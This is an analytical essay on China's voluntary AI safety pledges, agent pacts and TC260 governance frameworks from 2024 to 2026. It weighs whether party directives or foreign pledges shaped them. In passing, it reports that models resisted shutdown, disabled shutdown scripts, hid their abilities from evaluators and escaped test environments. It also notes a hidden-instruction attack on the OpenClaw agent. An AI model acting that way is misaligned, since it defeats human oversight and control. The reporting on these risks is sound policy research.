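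The first five commitments stayed the same. In the sixth, CAICT removed the references to agents and robots and added a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", without naming any. At the same session, Yu warned more specifically that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing risks. Under it, signatories also promise to help close the "intelligence divide" through public education and training.

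AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described AIIA's July text as a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". If that is right, China's best-known AI start-up stayed out of an expanded safety pledge only three months after Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented", which matters for whether Party directives led to the companies' promises. A published reply called this account misleading. According to the reply, the July text was AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

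CAICT's publications mostly support the reply. According to the preamble, CnAISDA's members launched the framework, and none of them is a company. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists eight of them: two universities, two government think tanks and four research institutes. CAICT's announcement includes the full text in Chinese and English but no list of signatories. The version that IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, published four days later has no list either.

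CAICT's January 2026 report is stronger evidence. In one passage, CAICT reported that 22 companies had signed the December 2024 commitments and 20 developers had signed the Seoul Commitments. It described the July framework separately, as something CAICT had released, and gave no number of signatories. Since CAICT counted signatories to the other two, it would probably have mentioned any signatures on its own newer text.

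Five companies joined the original 17 signatories on a website that CAICT and AIIA launched at about the time of the conference: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Concordia AI listed these additions among the changes in the updated framework, and the confusion could have arisen because readers took this to mean that companies had signed the update. But the total comes to 22 only if all 17 original signatories, including DeepSeek, are still counted.

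It seems fairly clear that there was no second round of signing for DeepSeek to miss. The reply is less convincing when it calls the July framework a work plan, because the framework is a finished set of seven promises in the first person plural, which the launching institutions call "our code of conduct". CAICT announced that it would work with the "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice. It apparently expected companies that had signed the first text to carry out the second, without publicly asking them to sign again.

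The claim about DeepSeek could still be partly true. CAICT reported that 18 of the 22 companies disclosed their safety practices in July 2025, but it did not name them. The reply counts DeepSeek among the 18. If DeepSeek was instead one of the four that did not disclose, AI Frontiers was right that it was absent but named the wrong event. Concordia AI found the 43 published practices fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies, so the disclosures would not have revealed much in any case.

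None of the five newcomers is a leading developer of general-purpose models, and Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan still had not signed. CAICT's count of signatories had not grown by January 2026, six months later. If the leadership had been pushing companies to sign after Xi's study session on AI in April 2025, more of the country's main developers would probably have joined.

That session also had little influence on the changes to the text. The pledge already covered two of the systems Xi had asked for in April, monitoring and emergency response for infrastructure, and CAICT did not extend either in July. Most of what it added was about China's relations with other countries. CAICT reported that foreign guests at the conference had highly praised the voluntary commitments. The Chinese and English versions also seem to address different audiences. In Chinese, the institutions hope to win the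 trust of society (社会信任), which the English version translates as "the trust of the international community".

Diplomacy is therefore the simplest explanation for the July revision. AI Frontiers considers CnAISDA mainly a body for engaging with foreigners, with no staff or budget of its own. But diplomacy is also the government's business, and at the same session an official of China's planning agency confirmed that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", the first time any official had publicly done so. The leadership could have wanted a safety text to show to visitors without caring much about the details.

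At the same conference, CAICT also launched the Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reported four principles in it, including safety standards and responsible use. CAICT and its partners appealed to AI developers around the world, but the initiative did not commit any particular group of Chinese companies to the principles.

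### Three pledges on agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a set of agent safety commitments led by AIIA. The only account of them is a clause in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which doesn't give the exact day, name the companies or quote the text. The content of the commitments is therefore unknown, including whether they mention the party.

Two events around the time of the signing may have influenced the pledge, though neither is likely to have started the work on it. The companies signed days after the January study session at which Yu lectured and Xi mentioned technology slipping out of control. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China. A few days is very little time to draft a pledge and recruit 13 companies, and Concordia AI notes that AIIA was already developing industry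 standards for agents before OpenClaw took off.

OpenClaw's popularity led to official and industry action within weeks, without a new statement from the party leadership. In March, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could cause the software to leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. AIIA then collected good practices from the cloud companies that host agents like OpenClaw and ran security tests.

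A different convener, an industry body called the China Internet Association, released the next pledge at a forum in Beijing. It is a self-regulatory pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported it on 13 July and named Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine (another name for Volcano Engine) among the 31 first signatories. The pact has the most signatories of the four pledges but is probably the narrowest. It covers privacy, which is important for agents that can read a user's messages and files but is fairly different from the dangers that frontier safety researchers usually have in mind.

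The association also released a pact on mini-programs, the small applications that run inside larger ones such as Tencent's WeChat. Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu were among its signatories. Alongside this pact, the agent pact looks like part of the ordinary self-regulation of internet platforms. The agent pact came out at least four days before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, so the speech did not prompt it.

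CAICT again acted as convener on 4 November 2026, when it led 20 founding organisations in issuing the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi took part. The number of companies may be slightly below 20, since CAICT is a research institute. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), the founding companies promised to take the lead in carrying out the convention and to accept oversight by industry associations and the public.

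Four of the convention's eight measures are recognisably about safety: ways to verify that an agent can be trusted, defences against attacks, better internal management of agents, and protection of users' data and rights. The other four aim to build the industry through shared infrastructure to connect agents, compatibility between different developers' systems, faster adoption in manufacturing and commerce, and wide access to the basic technology.

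The eight measures are closer to Chinese economic policy than to the leadership's warnings. The State Council's "AI+" policy, issued in August 2025, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, and the measure on manufacturing and commerce fits it closely. None of the measures is about human control, although Xi had raised loss of control in his July speech. The full text may cover more than the eight headings do.

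CAICT knew about the problem. Its January 2026 report described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 out of 100 tests, and according to Concordia AI, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February. Both the party leader and the organiser had raised the subject, so its absence from the headings probably reflects what the organisations were willing to promise, or the purpose of the convention.

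Government agencies were also working on agents that year. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) covers a policy document from the CAC and other agencies, and notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI law. Companies that expected rules on agents had a reason to agree on their own standards first, or at least to be seen helping. If that was their motive, they made the agent pledges more in response to government regulators and economic planners than to the party's statements on AI safety.

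Alibaba and Tencent signed at least three of the four pledges, so much of the activity comes from the same large companies. News reports name only a few of the signatories of the 2026 pacts, so DeepSeek and Moonshot may have signed even though those reports do not mention them.

### The pledges side by side

In the table, "none reported" means that news coverage of the pledge mentions no party document. The table includes the July 2025 framework because it expands the first pledge, although no company is known to have signed it.

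| Date | Convener | Signatories | Subject | Cites a party document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2024 | AIIA, with CAICT | 17 companies at first, 22 by July 2025 | AI safety in six areas | No |
| 26 July 2025 | CnAISDA, led by CAICT | None listed; research institutions launched it | The same six areas, plus international cooperation | No |
| Early February 2026 | AIIA | 13 companies | Safety of AI agents | Unknown |
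| July 2026 (reported on 13 July) | China Internet Association | 31 companies | Personal data and AI agents | None reported |
| 4 November 2026 | CAICT | 20 founding organisations | Development and self-regulation of AI agents, in eight measures | None reported |

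## The case that party directives drove the promises

None of the pledges is known to cite a party document. People who think the party drove them would not find this surprising, because in their view China's leaders seldom need to order a specific measure. Every ministry, regulator and official think tank can tell from a phrase in a plenum decision what its superiors will ask about for the next five years, and each then looks for something to show them. CAICT answers to a ministry and runs AIIA, and Chinese industry bodies rarely act against the party's priorities, so CAICT would naturally produce a safety pledge. The companies would sign because signing is a small burden and refusing might annoy people with influence over their business.

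For the plenum's half-sentence on AI safety to have driven the companies' promises, party officials had to study it, regulators had to turn it into plans and standards, and MIIT or its think tank had to take the idea to companies. There is good evidence that regulators produced the plans and standards, weaker evidence that they did so because of the plenum, and very little evidence about how the idea reached the companies.

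### Why half a sentence might be enough

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described Chinese policymaking as "experimentation under hierarchy". Central leaders set a goal and leave the method open, lower officials experiment, and the leaders turn whatever works into national policy. Ambitious officials have reason to try something early, because success gets noticed, but to keep it small, because the leaders can disown a failure. Heilmann based the idea mostly on economic reforms that provinces and cities tried first, so it applies only loosely to a think tank in Beijing.

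Applied to AI safety, Heilmann's account predicts that several agencies would start different projects soon after the plenum, beginning with those that need few resources and are easy to reverse, such as frameworks and pledges, and leaving laws until last. That is roughly what happened. The account also predicts that the leaders would eventually endorse the experiments that went well, but no top leader is known to have endorsed the pledges. The theory is weak evidence about whether party directives caused the pledges, because officials in Heilmann's cases often began experimenting before the leaders had asked for anything, so a pledge that CAICT thought of by itself would look much the same from outside.

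The party's study guide was slightly more specific than the plenum's clause. According to Concordia AI, the guide told officials not to sacrifice safety for development and called for "constraint-based guidance". An official who took that literally would probably have written a rule before organising a voluntary pledge.

The clearest case of someone treating the clause as an instruction is the December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank close to the security services. The essay's lead author runs the office of CICIR's research centre on national security, which the party's propaganda department approved. The essay called AI safety a key area of work for five years because the plenum decision had included it. The party-driven account attributes the same reasoning to officials in general.

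According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay rejected developing first and governing later. It recommended preventing the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, making AI easier to interpret, taking legal action against AI-driven cyberattacks, and involving many parties in oversight. An industry pledge would fit under the last of these. But the essay is unlikely to have prompted the pledge, because both appeared in the same month. Security researchers may also have read the clause differently from officials whose main job is to promote industry.

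### What the regulators did

TC260 was the first to act, publishing version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, less than two months after the plenum. The framework lists AI risks and suggested responses. The China Media Project presented it as a first look at the oversight system the plenum had asked for, though it compared the text to a roadmap or even a wish list. It also traced the idea of such a system to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

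The CAC, which supervises TC260, gives the same origin. In its September 2025 statement on version 2.0, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC said that TC260 had issued version 1.0 to implement the Initiative. A year later, the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gave the same reason for versions 1.0 and 2.0. Neither statement mentions the plenum.

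One possible explanation is that Xi wrote the Initiative for foreigners and TC260 wanted foreign readers, since it published the framework in both English and Chinese. Sheehan and Singer (2025) considered this in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* but concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic use. The CAC had released version 2.0 during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the CAC chose to tell a largely Chinese audience that it was acting on the Initiative.

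This partly supports the case for party directives. The Initiative was also Xi's, and it came before both the British and Seoul summits, so the party could have set the direction before the Seoul Commitments existed. But leading American AI companies had already made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. The Initiative also assigned no task to any Chinese agency, and almost eleven months passed before TC260 published its framework. Given the dates, the plenum might plausibly have made the work urgent and the Initiative might have given it official justification, but no public document confirms this.

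Later versions were more detailed. Version 2.0 graded risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer found that it also gave more space to open-source models, weapons knowledge and loss of control, for which it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, also uses some of the leaders' language. One of its five principles calls for laws, technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control. Xi had asked for the same things in his speech to the World AI Conference two months earlier. TC260 could have included them without the speech, though, because Version 2.0 already had a principle on preventing loss of control and Xi had first asked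 for monitoring, warning and emergency response in April 2025. TC260 also wrote that it was looking for answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. These are probably the questions about coexistence, security, ethics and inclusiveness that Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) presented alongside Xi's speech.

China's leaders seem to have supplied some of the framework's headings, while specialists supplied most of the content under them, including the technical detail. Citing industry reports, TC260 described models that had disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from evaluators and broken out of test environments into real computer systems. The leaders have not publicly discussed anything so specific.

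TC260 then began turning the framework into standards. In January 2025 it published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control, agent safety and risk assessment. The plan's stated purpose was to implement version 1.0 of the framework, so it is at least one step removed from any party text. By October 2025, TC260 had finalised some of the standards, which covered labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, it had also invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

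Companies take part in this work. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and Volcano Engine helped write TC260's January 2026 draft guideline on using AI safely. Several of these companies or their affiliates had signed the December 2024 pledge. Through this work, their staff could learn what regulators wanted without receiving an order, but they could also tell regulators what the companies wanted.

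### MIIT and the emergency planners

MIIT's AI standards committee is more closely linked to the pledge, because MIIT oversees CAICT. The committee first met on 27 December 2024, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*, three days after AIIA announced the pledge. If MIIT was under pressure to show progress on the plenum's safety clause, the meeting was an easy occasion to mention it.

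Xinhua's official news report, *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024), gave a different reason, describing the committee as part of an effort to advance the AI industry. It connected the committee to the Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's annual meeting on the economy, which had called for an "AI-plus" initiative earlier that month. That call was also a directive from the leadership, but it was about growth, and the report doesn't mention safety.

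Safety was still part of the committee's work. In March 2025 it published a draft guide to standards it planned to complete in two to three years, including some on interpretability, risk classification and agents. This is a real programme of safety work from MIIT's side of the government, but it doesn't show that the plenum's safety clause prompted the ministry to act.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which Concordia AI saw as building on the plenum, is better evidence that the clause spread through the government. But the plan replaced one from 2005, so its drafters might have added AI to the list of national risks even without the clause.

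In September 2025, TC260 followed with guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They sort incidents involving harmful content, data and cyberattacks into four levels of severity, and tell AI service providers to prepare response teams, run drills and report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* connected the guidelines to Xi's request for emergency response systems that April. The guidelines closely follow China's existing rules for cybersecurity incidents and do not cover loss of control of AI, so TC260 seems to have met Xi's request largely by adapting those rules.

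The table separates the reason given for each step from the connections that outside analysts have made.

| Date | Step | Stated basis | Who connects it to the plenum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TC260 framework 1.0 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China Media Project |
| December 2024 | CICIR essay | Third Plenum decision | The essay itself |
| December 2024 | MIIT standards committee | Central Economic Work Conference, in Xinhua's report | No known source |
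| January 2025 | TC260 standards plan | Framework 1.0 | Concordia AI |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Unknown | Concordia AI |
| September 2025 | TC260 framework 2.0 | Framework 1.0 and new risks | No known source |
| September 2025 | TC260 emergency guidelines | Unknown | No known source; Concordia AI cites Xi's April 2025 remarks |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law revision | Unknown | No known source |
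| September 2026 | TC260 framework 3.0 | Earlier frameworks and the "questions of the times" | No known source |

### Legislation has moved more slowly

The plenum does not seem to have brought a national AI law closer, though such a law would be the most obvious way to build the oversight system that the plenum asked for. The State Council was already preparing the law two months before the plenum. In July 2024 an official of the legislature signalled a gradual approach that would rely on existing rules and minor legislation. A January 2025 conference on law enforcement priorities noted the need to fill legal gaps on AI, but by March the legislature was promising only research.

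The plenum's idea of AI safety oversight entered national law fifteen months later, in October 2025, when the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, and Concordia AI found that it places no new obligations on AI developers.

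Binding measures picked up in 2026. In September 2025, Geopolitechs had argued, fairly at the time, that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and preferred to exert influence through TC260's annual frameworks. Interim rules on AI services that imitate human interaction then took effect in July 2026, according to a weekly digest from a Chinese national engineering research centre. A later issue reported that the national standards agency had also approved work on a mandatory safety standard for agents.

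On 31 July 2026, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up the AI law. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference two weeks earlier may have encouraged him. But the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 had already called for faster work on the law, so the effort probably did not begin with the speech. All of this came far too late to explain why companies signed a pledge in December 2024.

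### From the ministry to the companies

CAICT's own writing is the best place to look for a link between the plenum and the pledge. Its December 2024 report on AI risk cites the plenum twice. CAICT first used the plenum's decision as proof that China was planning for AI risks systematically. It later opened an account of Chinese risk controls with the decision, then described how companies comply through registration and safety assessments.

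CAICT did not use the plenum to argue that industry should do more to regulate itself, though that is where it would have helped the report most. CAICT gave Xi's Initiative more prominence, opening the report with it and recommending that China turn it into more concrete action through bodies such as the United Nations and the G20.

The July 2025 framework follows a similar pattern. The preamble, which IT Home published in full, mentions neither the plenum nor a speech by Xi. It does contain a promise to use "high-level security" to support "high-quality development", a pairing that officials use often. Its warning about unpredictable risks also closely resembles a line in the Initiative. The framework was clearly written with knowledge of the party's language, but its stated reasons were to seize development opportunities and win trust.

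CAICT's announcement of that framework contains the closest thing to an admission of state involvement. In the version carried by Secrss, the foreign guests praised "China" for actively promoting voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies. So CAICT did not present the pledges as the companies' idea alone. However, "China" could mean the party leadership, MIIT or CAICT itself, and CAICT gave no reason for the promotion in that sentence.

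The absence of party citations from a voluntary pledge tells us fairly little, because even news coverage of a standard that a ministry formally approved can leave out the party. In July 2026, MIIT approved an industry standard on managing AI risks, which CAICT had written with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. Song (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, explained the standard's background by referring to European, American, Singaporean and Chinese rules, without mentioning a party text.

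The standard is more useful as a comparison for how MIIT works with CAICT. It has an official number, a ministry approval and a starting date of 1 November 2026, so the ministry's backing is on public record. The December 2024 pledge has no similar record. MIIT could have encouraged the pledge in a meeting or a phone call, and CAICT would hardly have organised it against the ministry's wishes. But the available evidence supports little more than permission, which is much weaker than an instruction.

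In late August 2024, about five weeks after the plenum, the CAC rolled out an industry "self-discipline initiative" on data security, model compliance and ethical standards, according to the China Media Project. This gives the party-driven account some further support, because it shows that at least one regulator was turning to voluntary industry measures soon after the plenum. CAICT and AIIA may have wanted to do something similar on MIIT's side, although no source connects the two projects.

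### Citing the party to bless existing work

Sceptics answer much of this evidence by noting that Chinese agencies often cite a leader's words to give work already under way more authority. Even a clear reference to the plenum would therefore not prove that the plenum caused anything. AIIA's history fits this pattern well. CAICT used the alliance to start setting up a safety governance committee in December 2023, seven months before the plenum, and released a risk management system at the same time. AIIA's safety benchmark followed in April 2024.

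The China Media Project noted that many of the recommendations in TC260's framework were not new, and that TC260 had already created a process for removing sensitive material from training data. The Initiative would have been a convenient label for these measures whether or not it had prompted any of them.

Defenders of the party-driven account can reply that a leader's blessing can help a small project get staff, attention from a minister and signatures from companies that would otherwise ignore it. Without the plenum, AIIA might still have written a safety pledge but failed to get 17 companies to sign it. This is probably the most plausible way the directive could have mattered, but it would explain the number of signatories more than the pledge's existence or content.

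The objection also fits the plenum less well than it first appears. CAICT and the CAC could easily have borrowed the plenum's authority by naming it as the reason for their projects, but they mostly named the Initiative or gave practical reasons. This makes the evidence harder to dismiss as ritual, but it also leaves less evidence that they were thinking of the plenum.

A better test is whether an organisation does something different after the leaders say something new. TC260 did this at least once, when it issued guidelines on emergency response systems in September 2025, after Xi had asked for such systems in April. The evidence that company pledges changed in this way is much less clear. The convention on AI agents came out almost four months after Xi warned about loss of control in July 2026, yet none of the eight measures that ChinaTechNews listed mentions that risk.

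## The case that foreign pledges supplied the model

CAICT could learn from the Third Plenum decision that the leadership cared about AI safety, but not what a company should promise to do about it. It could find such promises in foreign pledges. In January 2025 Singer argued that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. He based this on the similar promises and wording, not on anything the drafters had said.

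Other analysts have also noticed the resemblance, but Singer's claim has less independent support than it appears to. An AI Frontiers article that Singer wrote with two co-authors describes the Chinese pledge as closely mirroring the Seoul Commitments. Concordia AI found similarities in the promises on transparency and safety research, but did not claim that CAICT had copied them.

### What companies promised in Seoul

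The British and South Korean governments arranged the Seoul Commitments. The first signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

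The commitments center on a procedure for handling severe risks. A signatory assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, and explains how it chose them. It checks how close its models are to those thresholds and decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatory promises not to develop or deploy the model.

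For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It would test each new model for that ability and hold back any that had it until the safeguards were good enough.

Setting the threshold in advance matters because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to judge the risk acceptable. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that without preset thresholds, decisions may become ad hoc. Each Seoul signatory chooses its own thresholds, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government, and can define them by what a model can do, by estimated risk or by other factors. However they are defined, it should be possible to tell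 whether a model has crossed one.

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework setting out their thresholds and procedures, which gave outsiders something to check. The frameworks were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Signatories can leave out commercially sensitive details, but should share these privately with trusted parties such as their home governments.

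The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming, cybersecurity, reporting what models can and cannot do, and research on risks to society. The list repeats almost item for item what leading American companies had promised the White House in July 2023. Most of the similarities Singer found are with this list rather than the thresholds. CAICT might therefore have taken the same ideas from the White House commitments, which CAICT's December 2024 risk report also describes.

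### Zhipu signs, and two others follow

The UK government (2024) highlighted the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates when it announced the commitments. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, which Singer ranked third in China among suppliers of language models to businesses. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much a global pledge would need them. Singer did not name these companies, but he cautioned that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

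One possible reason for their absence is that the Chinese government did not join the summit's official statements. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the main declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and China was not among them. China also did not join the next day's ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A Chinese company that signed was making a promise to two foreign governments at a meeting whose conclusions its own government did not endorse.

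Signing does not seem to have got Zhipu into trouble, however. At a Beijing conference the following month, its chief executive highlighted the company's part in the commitments, according to Concordia AI. He would probably have kept quiet if the authorities had disapproved. Larger companies may still have been more cautious than a start-up.

Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) noticed them in an updated list of signatories, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also records the update. The four additions brought the number of signatories to 20. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the same total for September 2025, so it appears no other Chinese company joined in the seven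 months after Paris.

### The American frameworks that CAICT recommended

The best direct evidence of borrowing is a follow-up request that Concordia AI reported, in which CAICT, the Chinese organiser, referred signatories to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples. The wording of the pledge is weaker evidence, because analysts have to guess at its source from similar phrases.

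Both documents are frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. It helped Anthropic write the first such policy, published that September, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. OpenAI published its own in December 2023. Under both, the company tests its models for particular dangerous abilities and must add safeguards or hold a model back if it finds them.

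The governments behind the Seoul Commitments asked other companies to adopt much the same approach. CAICT was therefore recommending the practice the Seoul Commitments were based on. This is good evidence of foreign influence, but not of influence from the Seoul Commitments in particular.

CAICT also pointed companies to rules on thresholds and stopping that it had left out of its own pledge. It may have hoped they would go further than they had been willing to in public. A simpler explanation is that it wanted examples of how to test for dangerous abilities, and these were two of the best known. Concordia AI's account fits the simpler explanation better, because it connects the reference to evaluation methods, not decisions about when to stop.

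The request came after the companies had signed, so it does not show what CAICT's staff consulted when they drafted the pledge, though they already knew of the Seoul Commitments. CAICT's own advice in the December 2024 risk report resembled a promise to stop but was weaker. CAICT advised organisations to consider delaying or cancelling a system if a high-priority risk would have a large effect and they could not reduce it quickly.

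But CAICT also advised organisations to be flexible in adjusting what they count as an acceptable risk, which is nearly the opposite of fixing a threshold in advance. Such advice is common in corporate risk management, and CAICT's report discusses American and international standards on the subject, so its staff could have written the advice without the Seoul Commitments.

A year later, CAICT was still using an American company as its example for the most serious dangers. Its January 2026 report gives two examples of how a developer should set its risk rules. It uses Alibaba for basic compliance, which covers matters such as personal information, content and intellectual property, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for frontier risks. The framework's four areas of concern are cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. CAICT singled out the rule that OpenAI may deploy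 only models rated medium risk or lower.

CAICT cited the second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, but described the scheme in the original version, from December 2023. Its staff may well have learned the scheme from the original, which was in force when they wrote the pledge. CAICT praised Chinese companies throughout the report, so it presumably would have used one as its example here, instead of OpenAI, if any had published something comparable.

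### A Chinese framework on the foreign pattern

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It follows the foreign pattern much more closely than the December pledge does. Under the framework, a developer identifies severe risks, sets thresholds, tests its models against them and chooses safeguards. The thresholds are "red lines" and the "early warning indicators" that come before them.

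According to Concordia AI, the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The two organisations also tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed the lines, and published the results in a technical report.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI took the overall structure of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework from foreign practice, along with many of the risks and some of the tools. Concordia AI described the framework as resembling frontier safety frameworks elsewhere. AI Frontiers reported that the lab ran evaluations with Inspect, software from the British government's AI safety institute. It also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw the lab's work converging with American and British evaluations in the risks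 it studied and the methods it used.

The framework also has some Chinese roots. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, had proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024 as part of his "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability. But Anthropic had published its policy ten months before that, so Zhou could have been adapting a foreign idea.

A framework from July 2025 cannot have influenced a pledge from December 2024, and its authors were not among the companies that signed. But it bears on Singer's suggestion that red lines would have seemed too restrictive for the pledge, because a state-backed lab published these red lines around the time of a conference that China's premier opened. At the same conference, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission presented Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on safety.

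This tolerance began before July. The CnAISDA coalition started work in Paris seven weeks after the companies signed, with CAICT as a founding member. Its founding document provides for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. So thresholds were acceptable in research guidance and in documents for foreigners. The difficulty was more likely in asking companies to bind themselves to thresholds, which is a narrower version of Singer's explanation.

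### Singer's argument about domestic versions

Singer sees the pledge as part of a wider pattern. He thinks China often signals that it will join an international effort by first launching a domestic project in "Party-speak", which gives the idea Chinese roots. He cites Xi's launch of the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit.

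If Singer is right, party language and foreign content should appear together, so finding one is not evidence against the other. The December pledge fits this well. It opens by describing AI's profound influence on economic and social development and the progress of human civilisation. The Initiative opens with almost the same words in the Chinese text that China (2025) submitted to a United Nations commission. The promises that follow in the pledge look much more like foreign ones.

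The 2023 example is less convincing. Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on China's overseas investment programme, so the date may have had little to do with the British summit. The Initiative is also hard to call a domestic version of the Bletchley declaration, because it is much broader, with principles on sovereignty, development and sharing AI's benefits, and Xi addressed it to other countries. China may have wanted its own position on record before other governments set the terms. Singer himself notes that China regards the two texts as complementary.

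The companies provide a better test of Singer's pattern, which predicts that they would sign at home first and abroad afterwards. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese pledge first and joined the Seoul Commitments just over six weeks later, ten days after Singer had raised the possibility that more Chinese companies would join. Zhipu signed in the opposite order. The other 14 original signatories of the Chinese pledge, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, do not seem to have joined the Seoul Commitments by September 2025.

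For most of the companies, the Chinese pledge has worked more as a substitute for the foreign one than as a step towards it, and CAICT may have partly intended this. In the English text of the pledge, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the companies call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community". A Chinese document with similar promises would let them seek that trust without answering to foreign governments.

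### A cause or the nearest draft?

Even if MIIT or CAICT had decided for purely domestic reasons to organise a safety pledge in late 2024, the staff drafting it would have looked at existing pledges. The Seoul Commitments were recent, well known and already in their files, so the result could have looked just like the pledge the companies signed. Although the similar clauses are good evidence of where the content came from, they are therefore weak evidence of why anyone wanted a pledge.

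If the Seoul summit had never happened, CAICT could probably still have produced a fairly similar text. AIIA had organised a joint pledge on self-discipline years earlier, so it did not need foreigners to give it the idea of a voluntary promise, and the White House commitments would still have supplied the provisions on red-teaming and public reporting. Without any foreign examples, CAICT would more likely have written a pledge about content, data and cybersecurity, on which Chinese regulators already had detailed requirements.

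CAICT's omissions also suggest that it used the Seoul Commitments as a convenient draft without being persuaded by them. If it had been persuaded, it would probably have kept their central idea, a risk threshold at which a company stops developing or deploying a model. It kept mostly the general good practices, which were less distinctive and easier to accept. However, CAICT may have wanted thresholds and dropped them to get more signatures.

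The Seoul Commitments are a more plausible cause than the White House commitments, which included no Chinese companies. The Seoul organisers asked Chinese developers directly, and when only one signed, the absence of the rest was publicly visible. CAICT followed the summits closely and might well have wanted to fill that gap with a Chinese pledge before the next one. This explanation is plausible, but nobody at CAICT, MIIT or the companies is known to have given it as a reason.

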